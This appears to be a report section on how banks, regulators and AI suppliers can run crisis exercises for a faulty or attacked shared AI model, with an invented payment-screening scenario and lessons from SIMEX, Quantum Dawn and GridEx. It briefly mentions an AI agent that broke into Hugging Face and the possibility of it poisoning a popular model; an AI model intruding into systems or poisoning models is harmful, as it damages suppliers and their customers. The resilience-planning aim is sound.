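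Firms could adapt this format to AI by turning off a shared model for a few hours and sending test payments through its planned replacement. They would learn how many payments the replacement can handle and how many it gets wrong. The volume would have to be realistic, because a handful of test payments from each bank would not show whether a backup supplier they all share would fail under their full load.

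### System-wide scenarios

In a system-wide scenario, the organisers collect each firm's planned response, work out the combined effect and report it to the firms, which then respond again. The Bank of England ran the world's first exercise of this kind, its system-wide exploratory scenario, between June 2023 and November 2024. It concerned a financial shock, not AI, but its method addresses a weakness of scripted exercises.

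The Bank of England (2024) ran an exercise with about 50 firms, including banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds, asset managers and clearing houses. In the scenario, geopolitical tensions caused a sudden market shock lasting ten business days, and a medium-sized hedge fund collapsed. The Bank also told the firms how around 40 market variables, such as interest rates and share prices, would move.

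In round one, the non-bank firms worked out how each day would affect them, what they would do and why. The banks explained how they would treat these firms as clients. All participants estimated how much margin they would pay or receive. Margin is cash or securities that one party hands over to cover possible losses on a contract. The Bank checked the answers, scaled them up to represent the whole market, and compared what firms expected of each other.

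The comparison revealed a serious mismatch between plans that could each have looked sensible to the firm that wrote them. Many funds and other non-banks planned to get through the crisis by borrowing more through repo, a form of short-term borrowing in which a firm sells bonds and agrees to buy them back later. The banks had the capacity to lend more but were worried about risk, so they generally did not plan to do so at the start of the shock, and in some cases would not even have renewed existing loans.

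In round two, the Bank and other regulators met the participants, told them about such mismatches and asked them to explain their choices. The Bank also made the scenario worse to reflect what the firms had said they would do. Corporate borrowing costs rose further, and it became harder to get repo and some of the contracts that firms use to protect themselves against losses. The firms then reconsidered what they would buy and sell.

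The exercise ended with trouble in the sterling corporate bond market. Pension schemes and others wanted to sell quickly, but banks would buy only a limited amount and other potential buyers arrived too slowly. The British government bond market held up better, with sales and purchases roughly in balance, partly because pension-related funds had built up larger reserves after the 2022 crisis.

In this exercise, the organisers supplied the initial shock, and the firms sold according to their own plans. In a scripted exercise, an organiser might instead have written "the corporate bond market seizes up" into day six and asked everyone to react. Letting firms follow their own plans can reveal a cascade that no organiser had imagined. It also gives firms a reason to change those plans, since they can see that their own actions contributed to the result.

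The same method would also work for a shared AI supplier. In the example of Providers A and B, the organisers would add up the ten banks' plans, tell the banks that both providers were down, and ask what they would do next. Perhaps four would hold back large payments until people had checked them. In a third round, the organisers could tell the banks waiting for those payments how much money had not arrived.

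The British exercise had only two rounds, and a real cascade may have many more steps. The Bank's staff still had to judge how far the firms' actions would move prices. The firms said what they would do with time to think, which may differ from what they would do in a panic. They were also larger than average.

The biggest drawback of this format for AI may be that it is slow. The exercise used firms' positions on 31 October 2023, when hedge funds were lending more cash than they borrowed in the repo market for government bonds. They became large net borrowers during 2024, so one of the starting assumptions was out of date before the final report appeared. A firm can give an AI agent new powers much faster than that, so organisers of an AI version would probably need to ask fewer questions and finish within weeks.

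### Getting AI and cloud suppliers to take part

If an AI supplier doesn't attend an exercise about its own failure, somebody else has to play its part. An organiser playing the supplier will probably answer the phone, know what has gone wrong and have time for each bank. The real company might have thousands of customers calling from many industries. It might not know the cause yet, or its lawyers might not let its engineers speculate. Only the supplier can say realistically how it would divide its attention among its customers.

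The Danish organisers largely avoided this problem by making the banks' technology companies full participants. Those companies specialise in serving banks. A global cloud company or AI developer is harder to attract, because one country's banks may be a small part of its business and it may not want to discuss its weaknesses in front of customers.

#### Britain's critical third parties

A 2023 law lets British regulators directly oversee large cloud providers. The Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA then jointly oversee the supplier. They can demand information, assess its resilience, and make and enforce rules, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology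 providers*. The supplier must also keep regulators and customers informed during a major incident, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*.

The Treasury has designated nine companies as critical third parties so far. The first four, in July 2026, were the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. On 17 November it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). BlackRock's inclusion could be useful for an exercise about models that react in the same way, because many financial institutions use its Aladdin software to manage investments.

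No company that mainly develops AI models is on the list. In January the Treasury Committee urged the government to designate major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. The government has since designated major cloud providers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to AI models, but regulators oversee only the services that are systemically important to finance, which may not include those models. More designations may follow, though the government expects the total to stay small.

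The Bank of England (2024) set out rules for designated companies, which include a chapter on scenario testing and on an exercise of the company's incident management playbook. This could bring suppliers into sector exercises. A playbook explains how a company will handle an incident, including how it will deal with customers, which is hard to rehearse properly without them. Regulators could encourage a cloud company to hold its exercise jointly with the banks that depend on it, so that both learn from the same event.

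The definition of disruption also suits AI quite well, because under the FCA (2024) rules it includes a service "not performing as intended as a whole or in part", as well as a complete failure. A model that answers promptly but wrongly seems to meet this definition if it is part of a service the regulators oversee, so a designated company could reasonably include a bad model update among its test scenarios.

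Regulators are asking for views by 19 January 2027 on how to recover the cost of overseeing cloud providers, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026).

#### The EU's list

The EU has a similar regime under its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). On 18 November 2025, its three financial supervisory authorities published a list of critical technology suppliers, which still appears to be current. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *European Supervisory Authorities reveal first CTPPs under DORA* says the list has 19 companies, whose services range from basic infrastructure to business and data services. They include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and IBM. The supervisors examine whether these companies manage their risks well enough to keep their services to financial firms running.

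To choose which technology providers to designate as critical, the European Supervisory Authorities began with registers in which financial firms record their technology contracts (ESMA, *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers*, 2025). Organisers of an exercise could also use such registers to identify suppliers that many firms share, and so decide whom to invite before anyone writes a scenario.

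An AI developer may be missing from these contracts if banks reach its model through another software company. Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third party providers* (2025) suggests that supervisors could still monitor such fourth parties more closely by examining how designated suppliers manage their subcontractors. The law firm also thinks some companies missing from the list arguably meet the criteria. The indirect route is slow for an exercise, because a software company that attends without the developer will have to pass on most of the difficult questions and wait for answers.

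The same large suppliers serve Britain and the EU, and they would have good reason to resist a separate exercise for every regulator. In January 2026 the British and European authorities signed a memorandum to cooperate on oversight, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026). A joint exercise would be a natural use of the memorandum, although it is mainly about reducing risks from cyberattacks and outages.

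#### Invitations and new powers

Suppliers can also attend without any designation. For its operational stress tests, the Bank of England invites institutions that it does not regulate to join as observers and advisers. They can tell the organisers whether a scenario is technically plausible, which is particularly useful for AI because few bankers or regulators would know. But advisers do not have to show how quickly they would repair their own services, so an AI developer that only advises would improve the scenario without showing its customers how it would respond to a failure.

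*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the British government proposed an addition to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. This would reach AI developers much more directly than a regime built around suppliers to finance. However, a power to inspect a company is different from getting its incident team to take part in a day-long exercise with banks.

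#### The rest of the guest list

The Danish test involved business managers, technology staff, lawyers and communications teams. An AI exercise also needs someone from each firm who understands what the model does there, and someone from the team that would do its work by hand. Senior managers may quickly agree that human reviewers will take over, while the head of the review team knows that six reviewers are too few to do the work.

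Organisers also have to include smaller firms. Small banks are less likely than large ones to have spare engineers or a second supplier, and the failure of one could leave its customers without money and damage confidence in similar banks. The Bank of England spoke to about 20 further firms during its system-wide scenario, which is an easy way to hear from some that can't spare a team for months.

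### Matching the format to the question

| Format | Usual length | Questions it can answer about an AI failure | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | A few hours | Who may switch off the model? Which plans contradict each other? | Whether the fallback works, and whether anyone would have noticed the fault |
| Real-time simulation | About a day | Can firms reach each other and the supplier in time? Do their public statements agree? | Exhaustion, growing backlogs and slow recovery |
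| Operational stress test | Weeks or months | How would the sector find and correct bad records? When would it be safe to reopen? | Whether real systems perform as firms expect |
| Live test of backup systems | Half a day, after months of preparation | Does the replacement for the model work? Can it carry every firm's load at once? | Hesitation, surprise and poor decisions |
| System-wide scenario | About a year and a half in the British case | Do firms' plans still work when everyone follows them? Could one firm's precaution cause another's failure? | The difference between what firms say and what they do under pressure |

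## Writing a scenario for an AI failure

Whatever the format, organisers need a scenario that puts participants under the right kind of pressure. Few banks have much practice with AI scenarios. Over 90% of bank executives believe they could cope with a major AI disruption, according to KPMG (2026), but around half have run only one scenario test for it and more than a quarter have run none. KPMG is a consultancy, so it has a commercial interest in these findings. Still, a single test covers only one scenario, and passing an easy one may make a bank more confident without making it safer.

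### The steps of scenario design

Organisers will learn more if they begin with an essential service and a hard decision about it, rather than with the fault, because participants with nothing to decide just listen to an account of the failure. The service might be same-day payments, and the decision might be whether to switch off a fraud model that nobody can yet prove is wrong.

British rules for single firms take the same approach. The PRA, which supervises banks and insurers, expects them to assume that a disruption has already happened and to test how they respond and recover, not how they might have prevented it. The organisers of an AI exercise can therefore explain in two sentences how a bad update got past the supplier's checks, then move on to the response.

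Next, they map what the service depends on. Each firm lists the model it uses, the companies behind the model, its fallback and the tools its crisis team would use. The organisers then compare the lists. The fallbacks deserve as much attention as the models, since several banks may be relying on the same spare capacity, as in the example of the ten banks and two providers.

The fault has to be severe enough that no firm can deal with it by following its own plan. The Bank of England's *SIMEX 24* (2024) describes a conventional example, an infrastructure failure so serious that the whole financial sector had to shut down and restart. British regulators ask firms to test against scenarios that are "severe but plausible". That phrase is vague enough that The Investment Association (2024), the trade body for fund managers, produced a guide to it, which includes circumstances unlikely to be severe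 enough. The organisers can check on paper whether each firm's plan would deal with the fault. If the plans work, the organisers can make the fault worse or remove something the plans rely on.

Then they write the injects, preferably working backwards from the hardest decision. They ask what people would know by that point, what they would wrongly believe, and who would have told them. A few injects should be irrelevant, because people receive many irrelevant messages during a real incident.

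Each participant should receive only what it would see in a real incident. For example, a bank sees complaints from its own customers, the supplier sees its test results, and the regulator hears rumours. The most useful clue should go to a participant with no obvious reason to share it. The organisers also need a private record of what is actually happening in the scenario, or the people playing customers and journalists will contradict one another.

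Finally, the organisers decide what would count as a good response. If they leave this until afterwards, tired participants will probably conclude that they did well. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee already has a standard for payments, which says that firms should be able to complete them by the end of the day they are due, and should plan for cases where this is impossible or undesirable. The Bank of England found that most participants in one of its cyber stress tests did not have a mature understanding of this standard. An AI exercise also needs a second measure, because a bank could meet the deadline by switching off its fraud checks and letting fraudulent payments through.

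### What AI changes

In many conventional exercises, the organisers can announce the fault. An AI model may fail gradually while its output still looks normal, so the organisers have to supply data and see whether anyone notices the failure. Members of the AI Consortium, a group of practitioners that British regulators convened, discussed gradual failures in June. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), a provider's outage could spread disruption within minutes, but similar errors at many firms might build up slowly and become visible only when somebody compares the firms.

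Suppose four banks use the same fraud model, and one day it holds back a quarter more payments than usual at each of them. At any one bank, a rise that large happens by chance on one day in ten, so nobody worries. Comparing the banks' figures helps because, if they were independent, all four would see such a rise on the same day only once in 10,000 days (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). In practice they are not independent, because paydays and month ends affect every bank. A scenario writer can therefore set the exercise at the end of a month, so that each bank has an innocent explanation for the rise.

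People may also be slow to suspect a model that has worked well for them. ESRB (2025), a report by scientific advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board, warns that accuracy in some tasks can lead people to trust AI in tasks beyond its ability.

The cause may remain unknown for days after somebody notices the problem. A rise in blocked payments could come from a bad update, poisoned data, an attack or a real wave of fraud. One of the consortium's working groups proposed four steps: identify the type of failure, detect its signs, establish the minimum evidence needed to diagnose it, and apply controls prepared in advance. An exercise should probably make people use those controls before the diagnosis is complete, because customers will not wait for it. The organisers can end the exercise without revealing the cause.

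The same model can also behave differently at each firm, because firms write their own instructions for it, connect it to their own documents and choose how much it may do without a person. The consortium's members noted that a firm has to manage this whole system, and that models within it can change independently. Each firm in an exercise therefore needs its own symptoms, since a model that works well at one bank may not work well at another.

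For the same reason, restoring an old version may not restore good behaviour. A bank may have rewritten its instructions to suit the new version. Its system may also look up recent decisions before making the next one, and those decisions now include several days of mistakes. This risk is inferred from how firms build such systems, not from a known incident at a bank. It is easy to include in a scenario, and it exposes participants who assume that rolling back ends the problem.

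An AI attacker can do damage before a crisis group next meets. The Bank of England reported in July that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to complete a difficult task set by the UK's AI Security Institute, which involved working out how a piece of software functions, compared with about 12 hours for a human expert. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-5.5. If a crisis group meets every two hours, an attacker working at that speed could complete eleven such tasks between meetings. This was a controlled test, and real targets defend themselves. Even so, at least one inject in a scenario about an AI attacker should do its damage before the next meeting, to test whether anybody had authority to act alone.

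The failure may also disable the responders' own tools. The Bank's July report warned that firms could come to rely on a handful of frontier AI providers to find and fix security flaws. Organisers should ask beforehand which assistants the crisis teams use to search records or draft statements, and remove any that run on the model that fails in the scenario.

### The British scenario library

Britain's financial sector has a shared collection of scenarios called the Dynamic Scenario Library. The Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), which brings together financial firms, market infrastructures and the authorities, maintains it. The trade body UK Finance describes the library as the industry's guide to the severe but plausible scenarios that firms are testing. Version 1.1, from October 2025, is public.

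CMORG's AI taskforce has contributed two scenarios about attackers' use of AI, which Breeden mentioned to the Treasury Committee. Scenarios of this kind were a reasonable place to start. They test whether a firm can contain an intruder and recover when the attack is faster or more convincing than usual.

But the pair leaves out the failure that banks know least about, in which a model that many of them share starts making mistakes without any attack. A bank under attack calls its security team, but its complaints department may be the first to notice a faulty fraud model. A cyber scenario also gives participants much of the diagnosis, so they don't have to ask whether anything is wrong or whether they can still trust last week's version of the model.

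The two scenarios are also meant for testing by individual firms. A sector exercise could borrow them, but the organisers would have to work out what other banks, the clearing house and the supplier were doing at the same time. CMORG's next major publication on AI, its June 2026 guidance, did not fill this gap. It concerns frontier AI and cyber resilience, as A&O Shearman's *CMORG guidance on frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026) explains.

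### An invented scenario: the Monday update

Everything in this scenario is invented, including the numbers. It is a one-day real-time simulation, preceded by three days of routine figures.

Six banks, A to F, rent the same AI model from one provider to screen outgoing payments. At Banks A to D, the system holds any payment the model flags as risky until a person releases it. Bank E's staff treat the flags as advice. Bank F waits a week before installing each new version, as a precaution. A clearing house also uses the model to sort messages from its members, and a grid operator uses it to read notices from power stations about planned and unplanned outages.

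On Monday evening the provider updates the model. The new version misreads some dates that appear next to a long contract number, a common layout in energy trading. At the banks, ordinary payments now look backdated, which is a sign of fraud. At the clearing house and the grid operator, urgent messages end up in another day's queue. The participants know none of this. The vital service is same-day payments, and the main decision is what to do with the model before anyone has proved that it is at fault.

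| Time | Inject | Who receives it | Decision it forces | What observers record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday to Thursday | Daily figures for 20 systems. Held payments are up by a quarter at Banks A to D and normal at E and F. | Each bank, its own figures only | Is this worth a phone call? | Who noticed, when, and whom they told |
| Friday, 08.30 | A power generator complains that its margin payment, due at noon, has not left the bank. | Bank C | Release one payment, or look for others like it? | Whether anyone connects the complaint with the week's figures |
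| 09.15 | An engineer's test shows the new version misreading some dates. The public status page still says "all normal". | Provider; everyone can see the status page | Warn customers before knowing how far the fault extends? | Minutes until the first warning, and its wording |
| 10.00 | A duty engineer finds two of today's outage notices in Monday's queue. | Grid operator | Stop using the model and ring the power stations? | Whether the operator tells anyone outside the energy sector |
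| 10.45 | The generator's margin has not arrived. Bank C gets a forecast of its backlog with and without the model. | Clearing house and Bank C | Extend the deadline or prepare for a default? Keep the model or drop it? | Whether each knows what the other is considering |
| 12.30 | The provider restores the old version. Held payments return to normal everywhere except Bank B. | Each bank, its own figures only | Is the old version safe to use? | What evidence each bank asks for |
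| 13.15 | The provider, no longer sure of the cause, takes the whole service offline. Bank D's crisis team loses the AI assistant that searches its records. | All participants; Bank D also gets an error message | Which payments should people check first? | How long Bank D takes to produce its next situation report |
| 15.00 | A journalist asks whether hackers are blocking people's wages. An anonymous post falsely claims responsibility. | All participants | What can they say without knowing the cause? | Contradictory statements, and payments still unsent at the close |

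The 10.45 inject contains the hardest choice, which is whether Bank C should switch off its faulty model. If the bank keeps the model, it will hold 600 payments during the day, and its reviewers can clear 480, so 120 will be late. Its old filter is cruder and would hold 1,200, leaving 720 late, six times as many. But the 120 late payments could include the generator's margin, and nobody at the bank knows whether the model is also letting real fraud through. Bank C could also keep the model for the moment and have its reviewers start with wages and payments to the clearing house, though no inject suggests this.

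Two clues are available only to people who ask. Bank F still runs the old version, so its normal figures are the best evidence that the update is to blame. The generator has emailed the clearing house to explain the delay, but the model has put the email in Monday's queue. Bank B's trouble after 12.30 comes from its own system, which looks up recent decisions and is copying the week's mistakes.

Before the exercise, the organisers write down what they hope to see. All margin payments should arrive the same day, and the clearing house should not declare a solvent generator in default. Somebody should compare figures from at least two banks by 10.30. The provider should warn its customers within half an hour of the failed test. No bank should return to automatic holds until it has tried the restored version on old payments whose correct treatment it knows. The times are arbitrary, but they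 give the observers definite targets to check.

### Trade-offs in the design

The Western Australian Government's guidance for emergency managers, *Appendix 3 Scenario Library*, recommends scenarios that mirror actual events because participants engage with them more authentically and organisers can judge their behaviour more accurately. Organisers need people who know the systems to help write a realistic scenario, but those people then know the plot. To keep it secret from the players, each firm can lend the organisers an expert who joins the control team and does not play. A very realistic script also reveals weaknesses, so organisers may want to leave the details of real fallbacks out of the version they circulate.

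In the Monday scenario, noticing the fault is part of the test, so even the subject of the exercise should be secret. An AI company on the guest list would reveal the subject, so the organisers could also invite a cloud company and a telephone operator and give them very little to do.

A more severe scenario tests more plans, but participants who find it implausible will spend their time disputing it. The Bank of England thinks that frontier AI may have made faster, larger and more correlated disruption more credible. Organisers can also defend a severe step by pointing to a precedent. If a provider withdraws its service from everyone at 13.15, they can cite Anthropic, which cut off all foreign users of two models in June, though for legal reasons. The Monday scenario stops short of a blackout because the grid operator would have to fail in several further ways first, and its engineers would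 point this out.

A script ensures that participants face the hard decisions on time, but their actions can contradict it. The 13.15 shutdown depends on Bank B having told the provider that its problems are continuing. If Bank B hasn't done so, the provider has no reason to doubt that its repair worked, and the control team needs another way to continue the exercise. It would be sensible to script the fault and events outside the participating organisations, and to let the participants' effects on one another follow from what they do. This takes more controllers and makes results harder to compare from year to year.

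Several shocks at once can be more realistic than one. *CROs urged to use ‘creative’ stress tests for interconnected risks* (Lai, 2026) argues for such tests because AI, cyber threats and geopolitics now carry shocks from one type of risk to another more quickly. SIFMA's eighth Quantum Dawn exercise also combined several shocks. For a first exercise on a faulty model, though, a single shock is probably better, because if participants do badly under three, it is hard to tell which one caused the difficulty. In a second exercise, the organisers could add criminals who send fake "release your payment" links at 14.00, to test whether the banks start blaming them for everything that went wrong that morning.

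### The objection that scenarios rehearse the last crisis

Scenario writers draw on events they remember, so their exercises may prepare a sector for a repeat of a past event. CeFPro's *Rethinking scenario planning for real world resilience* warns that planners can miss new threats such as AI when they rely on backward-looking assumptions or work in teams of people who think alike.

The way the industry collects scenarios partly supports this objection. ORX's *AI Scenario Development Handbook* (2024), a guide for financial firms from an operational risk association, draws on its subscribers' existing AI scenarios and converts five news stories into scenarios. It appeared about two years before Mythos Preview. In Britain, the CMORG library contains the scenarios that firms are testing. It feeds into a register of the sector's main risks, which firms consult when they decide what to test. Government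 and regulators also contribute to the register, so it doesn't rely only on what firms already test, but a danger that nobody has tested may take a while to be added.

One reply, that the response matters more than the cause, is convincing for fallbacks and contact lists. A bank that has practised paying wages without its fraud model is better prepared whether the model broke, an attacker damaged it or a government withdrew it. The reply is much less convincing for noticing the fault, because practice with outages teaches people to look for a system that has stopped.

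Scenario writers can also adapt past events. The PRA suggests that firms consider near misses as well as incidents, including those in other sectors and countries. For example, the agent that broke into Hugging Face altered no public models, as far as the company could find, but a writer can ask what would have happened if it had poisoned a popular one.

According to the Bank of England, members of the AI Consortium cautioned against trying to forecast specific outcomes and preferred wargames that explore how things might fail. Open-ended play helps with this, but it cannot make up for a poorly chosen starting point. *The Scenario Culture* (Wheatcroft, Wynn and colleagues, 2019) describes scenario analysis as considering a small number of distinct futures, and writers can easily neglect the need for those futures to be distinct. A sector that has rehearsed ransomware four times would learn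 more from a scenario about a faulty model than from a fifth ransomware attack. The consortium's members also suggested testing scenarios in which AI advances faster than expected, for example in payments that AI agents make for customers. Few banks allow such payments today, so the writers would have no previous crisis to use as a model.

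## What exercises by banks and grid operators revealed

Banks and grid operators have rehearsed together for cyberattacks, a hurricane, a cut undersea cable and drone strikes. None of the scenarios organisers have made public centred on a faulty AI model, so the findings apply to AI failures only by analogy. Some still carry over well, because firms that share a problem tend to hinder one another whatever caused it.

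### British exercises: when to stop a service

SIMEX 2018 is one of the oldest British exercises and has the fullest public record. On 9 November 2018, 29 of the most systemically important firms and financial market infrastructures took part, together with the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury. Staff joined by conference call as a simulated cyberattack worsened and disrupted markets over several imagined days. Afterwards, each participant explained in writing how it would respond to a long outage at one of the world's largest banks. The Bank of England's *Sector Simulation Exercise* (2019) sets out four findings.

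The finding most relevant to AI concerns systems that are still running but may no longer be reliable. Firms with such systems differed widely in how much risk they would accept before suspending a service. The Bank recognised that these differences could have significant knock-on effects on markets and the wider economy.

Suppose two banks normally send each other £50 million an hour, and both see signs that some account balances are wrong. Bank A suspends outgoing payments at ten o'clock, while Bank B carries on. By two o'clock B has sent A £200 million and received nothing back, so it may have to delay paying a third bank. If the balances turn out to be wrong, B has also been passing on the errors for four hours. The banks would have avoided the cash shortage if both had suspended payments or both had carried on.

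The Bank and the industry planned to write guidelines on suspending services in a controlled way. Firms in the 2025 Danish test also chose conflicting measures, so the problem is not unique to Britain.

Differences in how banks store data also limited how much participants could help a paralysed competitor. A bank can't pay a rival's customers if it can't read the records of what they are owed. The plan was to work out what data and technology banks would need to serve those customers through other channels, and then write a playbook.

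Participants thought they had coordinated well on strategy but less well on operations. Executives can agree on a conference call that payments should resume at three, but it is harder for the technical teams at 29 firms to arrange it. The Bank promised a review of the sector's response framework and planned to bring in the Financial Sector Cyber Collaboration Centre, which could coordinate the technical work.

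The sector did better with public statements. Firms and UK Finance took less than an hour to agree on what to tell the public, a clear improvement that the Bank attributed to changes made after SIMEX 2016. The Bank still wanted firms to define and use technical terms consistently. In an AI failure, customers might think there had been two separate incidents if one bank called a bad model update an "outage" and another called it a "data error".

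Less is public about later exercises. SIMEX 22 was larger, with 50 regulated firms taking part over two days. But the Bank of England's *SIMEX 22* (2022), a short news release, describes the scenario only as a major operational disruption and leaves the findings to be considered by CMORG, the group that organises the series. The Bank said more about the scenario of SIMEX 24, in which the whole sector had to shut down and restart, but again announced no findings. That exercise rehearsed the Sector Response Framework, launched by CMORG in 2024, which governs how the sector responds together to a systemic incident.

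There may be good reasons for publishing so little, since an account of what would stop the British financial system from restarting would interest an attacker. But firms that did not take part have little to learn from, and an AI supplier that wants to know what banks would need from it in a crisis has to rely on information from 2018.

SIMEX 26 took place in October 2026 and simulated disruption at a global cloud provider, Business Quarter reports. Its findings are not public yet. The Google Cloud outage that King described happened the same month. Exercise planners could use this rare chance to compare what banks said they would do without a cloud provider with what they did on 20 October, though a fault in one availability zone is much milder than the loss of a global provider.

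Outsiders should learn more from the stress test that runs alongside SIMEX 26, since the Bank of England has committed to publishing general findings in summer 2027. The Bank has also widened these tests beyond payments and settlement. One of its aims is to help firms see themselves as managers of risk to the whole system. After the 2024 test, it concluded that firms needed to better understand their own role in keeping the financial system stable.

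The earlier stress tests led to one documented change in policy and one clarification. The FPC used the 2022 test to revise its standard for payments. The 2024 test raised the question of which transactions a bank should process first when it can't process them all. The payments that keep a clearing house running may not be the ones the bank's customers are waiting for, and the FCA requires firms to treat customers fairly. The FCA confirmed what part fair treatment plays when firms rank transactions by their importance to financial stability. Bank C in the Monday scenario would also have to choose which transactions to process first.

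The 2024 test also showed that firms needed to understand what disconnection involves. A bank that fears infection may want to cut every link to a troubled market infrastructure, but some links may be safe enough to keep, and cutting them would stop services that others depend on.

### American finance: plans that last a day

SIFMA's Quantum Dawn exercises have moved from attacks on stock markets towards failures at suppliers. In 2013 participants practised deciding whether to close the stock markets, and in 2015 they practised keeping them open during an attack. In 2017 technical staff defended a simulated network against an attack, and the 2021 exercise covered ransomware. Quantum Dawn VII, held from 14 to 16 November 2023, simulated the loss of a supplier. More than 1,000 people from over 170 financial institutions in more than 20 countries took part, according to the after-action report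 that SIFMA prepared with the consultancy Protiviti.

The supplier was Mammoth CTP, a fictional company whose cloud-based service the industry used to trade American government bonds and borrow in the repo market. On the first day Mammoth went offline, and SIFMA opened its crisis command centre to find out how badly firms were affected. On the second day participants discussed their plans, their communications and how they would recover and reconcile their records. On the third day they talked to Mammoth's chief executive and lawyer about whether the data was recoverable, and began the checks that firms make before reconnecting to a supplier.

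Participants learned only as the scenario unfolded that the fault lay with Mammoth and not with its cloud provider. A bank whose AI tool stops working could be unsure of the source for longer, because the software company, the model's developer and the cloud company might each, in good faith, refer it to one of the others.

In anonymous polls during the exercise, three-quarters of participants said they had already experienced the loss of a critical third party. SIFMA also found that 98% of firms had plans for such a loss, and 80% said their plans could cope with an outage of 24 hours or more.

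SIFMA notes in the same report that recovery from ransomware can take days or weeks, and that firms may wait longer before they consider it safe to reconnect. A 24-hour plan would cover only the first day of such an outage. If the 80% applied evenly to 170 institutions, about 34 could not promise even that. The true number could be higher or lower, because SIFMA reports some results by firm and others by participant, and a large bank may have sent several people.

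About 62% of respondents worked in information security, business resilience or crisis management. They would know whether a plan existed, but might know less about whether the trading desk could work by hand for a week. SIFMA's report also shows that people often rang a peer at another firm first when trouble started. That habit would help in an AI failure, when banks need to compare symptoms.

SIFMA made the next exercise much harsher. Quantum Dawn VIII ran from 4 to 6 November 2025, with about 1,000 participants and more than 100 financial institutions. It combined a tabletop exercise with discussions inside firms and panels of experts. The after-action report by SIFMA and Protiviti describes four shocks that overlapped:

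- A Category 5 hurricane came ashore near New Jersey and Long Island. It cut off power, flooded major data centres and kept critical staff from reaching their offices.
- Someone severed a large transatlantic communications cable, which disrupted traffic between the United States and Europe.
- Ransomware struck ACME Clearing, an invented global clearing house. ACME disconnected itself to limit the spread, and the company at the centre of American securities settlement, DTCC, cut its own link to ACME.
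- A hostile state claimed responsibility on social media for the cable and the ransomware, leaving firms to work out whether this was true.

The exercises combined several shocks so that the responses would compete for the same people and supplies. A security team examining malware can't also be moving equipment out of a flooded building, and two firms may be counting on the same delivery of generator fuel.

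Nearly two-thirds of participants were highly confident that their organisation could respond to several crises at once. They were especially comfortable with the storm, understandably, since the industry had been through Superstorm Sandy in 2012. But only 35% reported having passes that let essential staff into areas the authorities have closed. The Corporate Emergency Access System, which many firms had relied on for these passes, was also coming to an end.

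Staff who can work from home have less need of the passes, unless the storm also cuts off power and telephone lines at their homes. Someone then has to get into the building to shut equipment down safely or replace a broken part. The 35% of participants who reported having credentials were only about half as many as those who were highly confident. If the same people answered both questions, at least three in ten participants were highly confident without reporting any credentials.

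The undersea cable was the hardest element. In SIFMA's podcast about the results, *Inside Quantum Dawn VIII*, Andrew Retrum of Protiviti said two-thirds of participants had never tested a cable cut or weren't sure whether they had. A firm can inspect its own backup generator more easily than it can find out whether two telecoms companies, sold to it as alternatives, send their traffic through the same cable.

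Firms had trouble during Hurricane Sandy because their data centres were close together, so they spread them across the country in the following years. Stephen Byron of SIFMA pointed out in the podcast that the move to cloud computing may be concentrating them again at a few providers, although no individual firm had decided to reverse the earlier change.

Participants in Quantum Dawn VIII could focus on the shocks that mattered most to them. They liked this, and it let firms of very different sizes take part in one exercise. But a firm with weak telecoms arrangements could have spent most of its time on the hurricane, so the high confidence may partly reflect the freedom to choose.

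AI came up as a tool for both attackers and defenders. One panel discussed using it to spot threats and sort security alerts, and warned against relying on it too much or believing output it had made up. SIFMA's list of shocks does not include the loss or corruption of these tools, so the exercise offers little evidence of how a crisis team would manage if its AI assistant failed during the hurricane.

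SIFMA and the Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council followed up quickly on some points, publishing a new version of their framework for reconnecting a firm after a cyberattack in December 2025. SIFMA also supported an AI risk management framework for financial firms. It is exploring new exercise scenarios with partners at home and abroad, partly out of concern about the rapid spread of AI through finance.

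Progress has been slower on a simpler task, keeping a directory of crisis contacts. SIFMA began to build a global directory around its 2019 exercise. After the 2023 exercise it promised to maintain one, and the report on the 2025 exercise still lists building or maintaining a directory among the next steps. People change jobs and phone numbers, so a directory needs continual updating. Contacts at an AI developer that reorganises its teams every few months would be particularly hard to keep current.

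### The power grid and its telephones

Grid operators have a similar series of exercises called GridEx. NERC, which is responsible for the reliability of the North American grid, has held it every two years since 2011 through its ISAC. More than 370 organisations joined GridEx VIII in November 2025, 48% more than in 2023, according to the American Public Power Association (2025). They worked through a scenario from their own locations on 18 and 19 November, and a tabletop exercise followed on 20 November.

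The GridEx VIII scenario was a coordinated attack by a hostile state. It included a sporting event, military threats and drones, according to RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement* (2026). In the tabletop exercise, several drones attacked a nuclear power station and a transformer station. According to Unmanned Airspace's *NERC*, grid operators had to shed a great deal of load, meaning they cut off some customers to keep the rest of the system stable.

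No utility could solve the drone problem by improving its own plan, because American law treats a drone much like any other aircraft and a utility that brings one down risks penalties. NERC's spokeswoman told Utility Dive that companies could use detection equipment, but could deal with a drone only once it was safely on the ground, which was often too late. Participants also complained that government agencies gave them different guidance. NERC asked the American and Canadian governments to clarify what companies may legally use and what help they can expect.

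Organisers of an AI exercise should look for similar gaps in legal authority. For example, an AI supplier may have records showing which customers received a faulty update and what the model did with their data. Its engineers could send the relevant parts to every affected bank within minutes, but its lawyers may not know whether contracts and privacy law allow it. A facilitator who assumes that the supplier would send the records immediately would miss the most important delay in the exercise.

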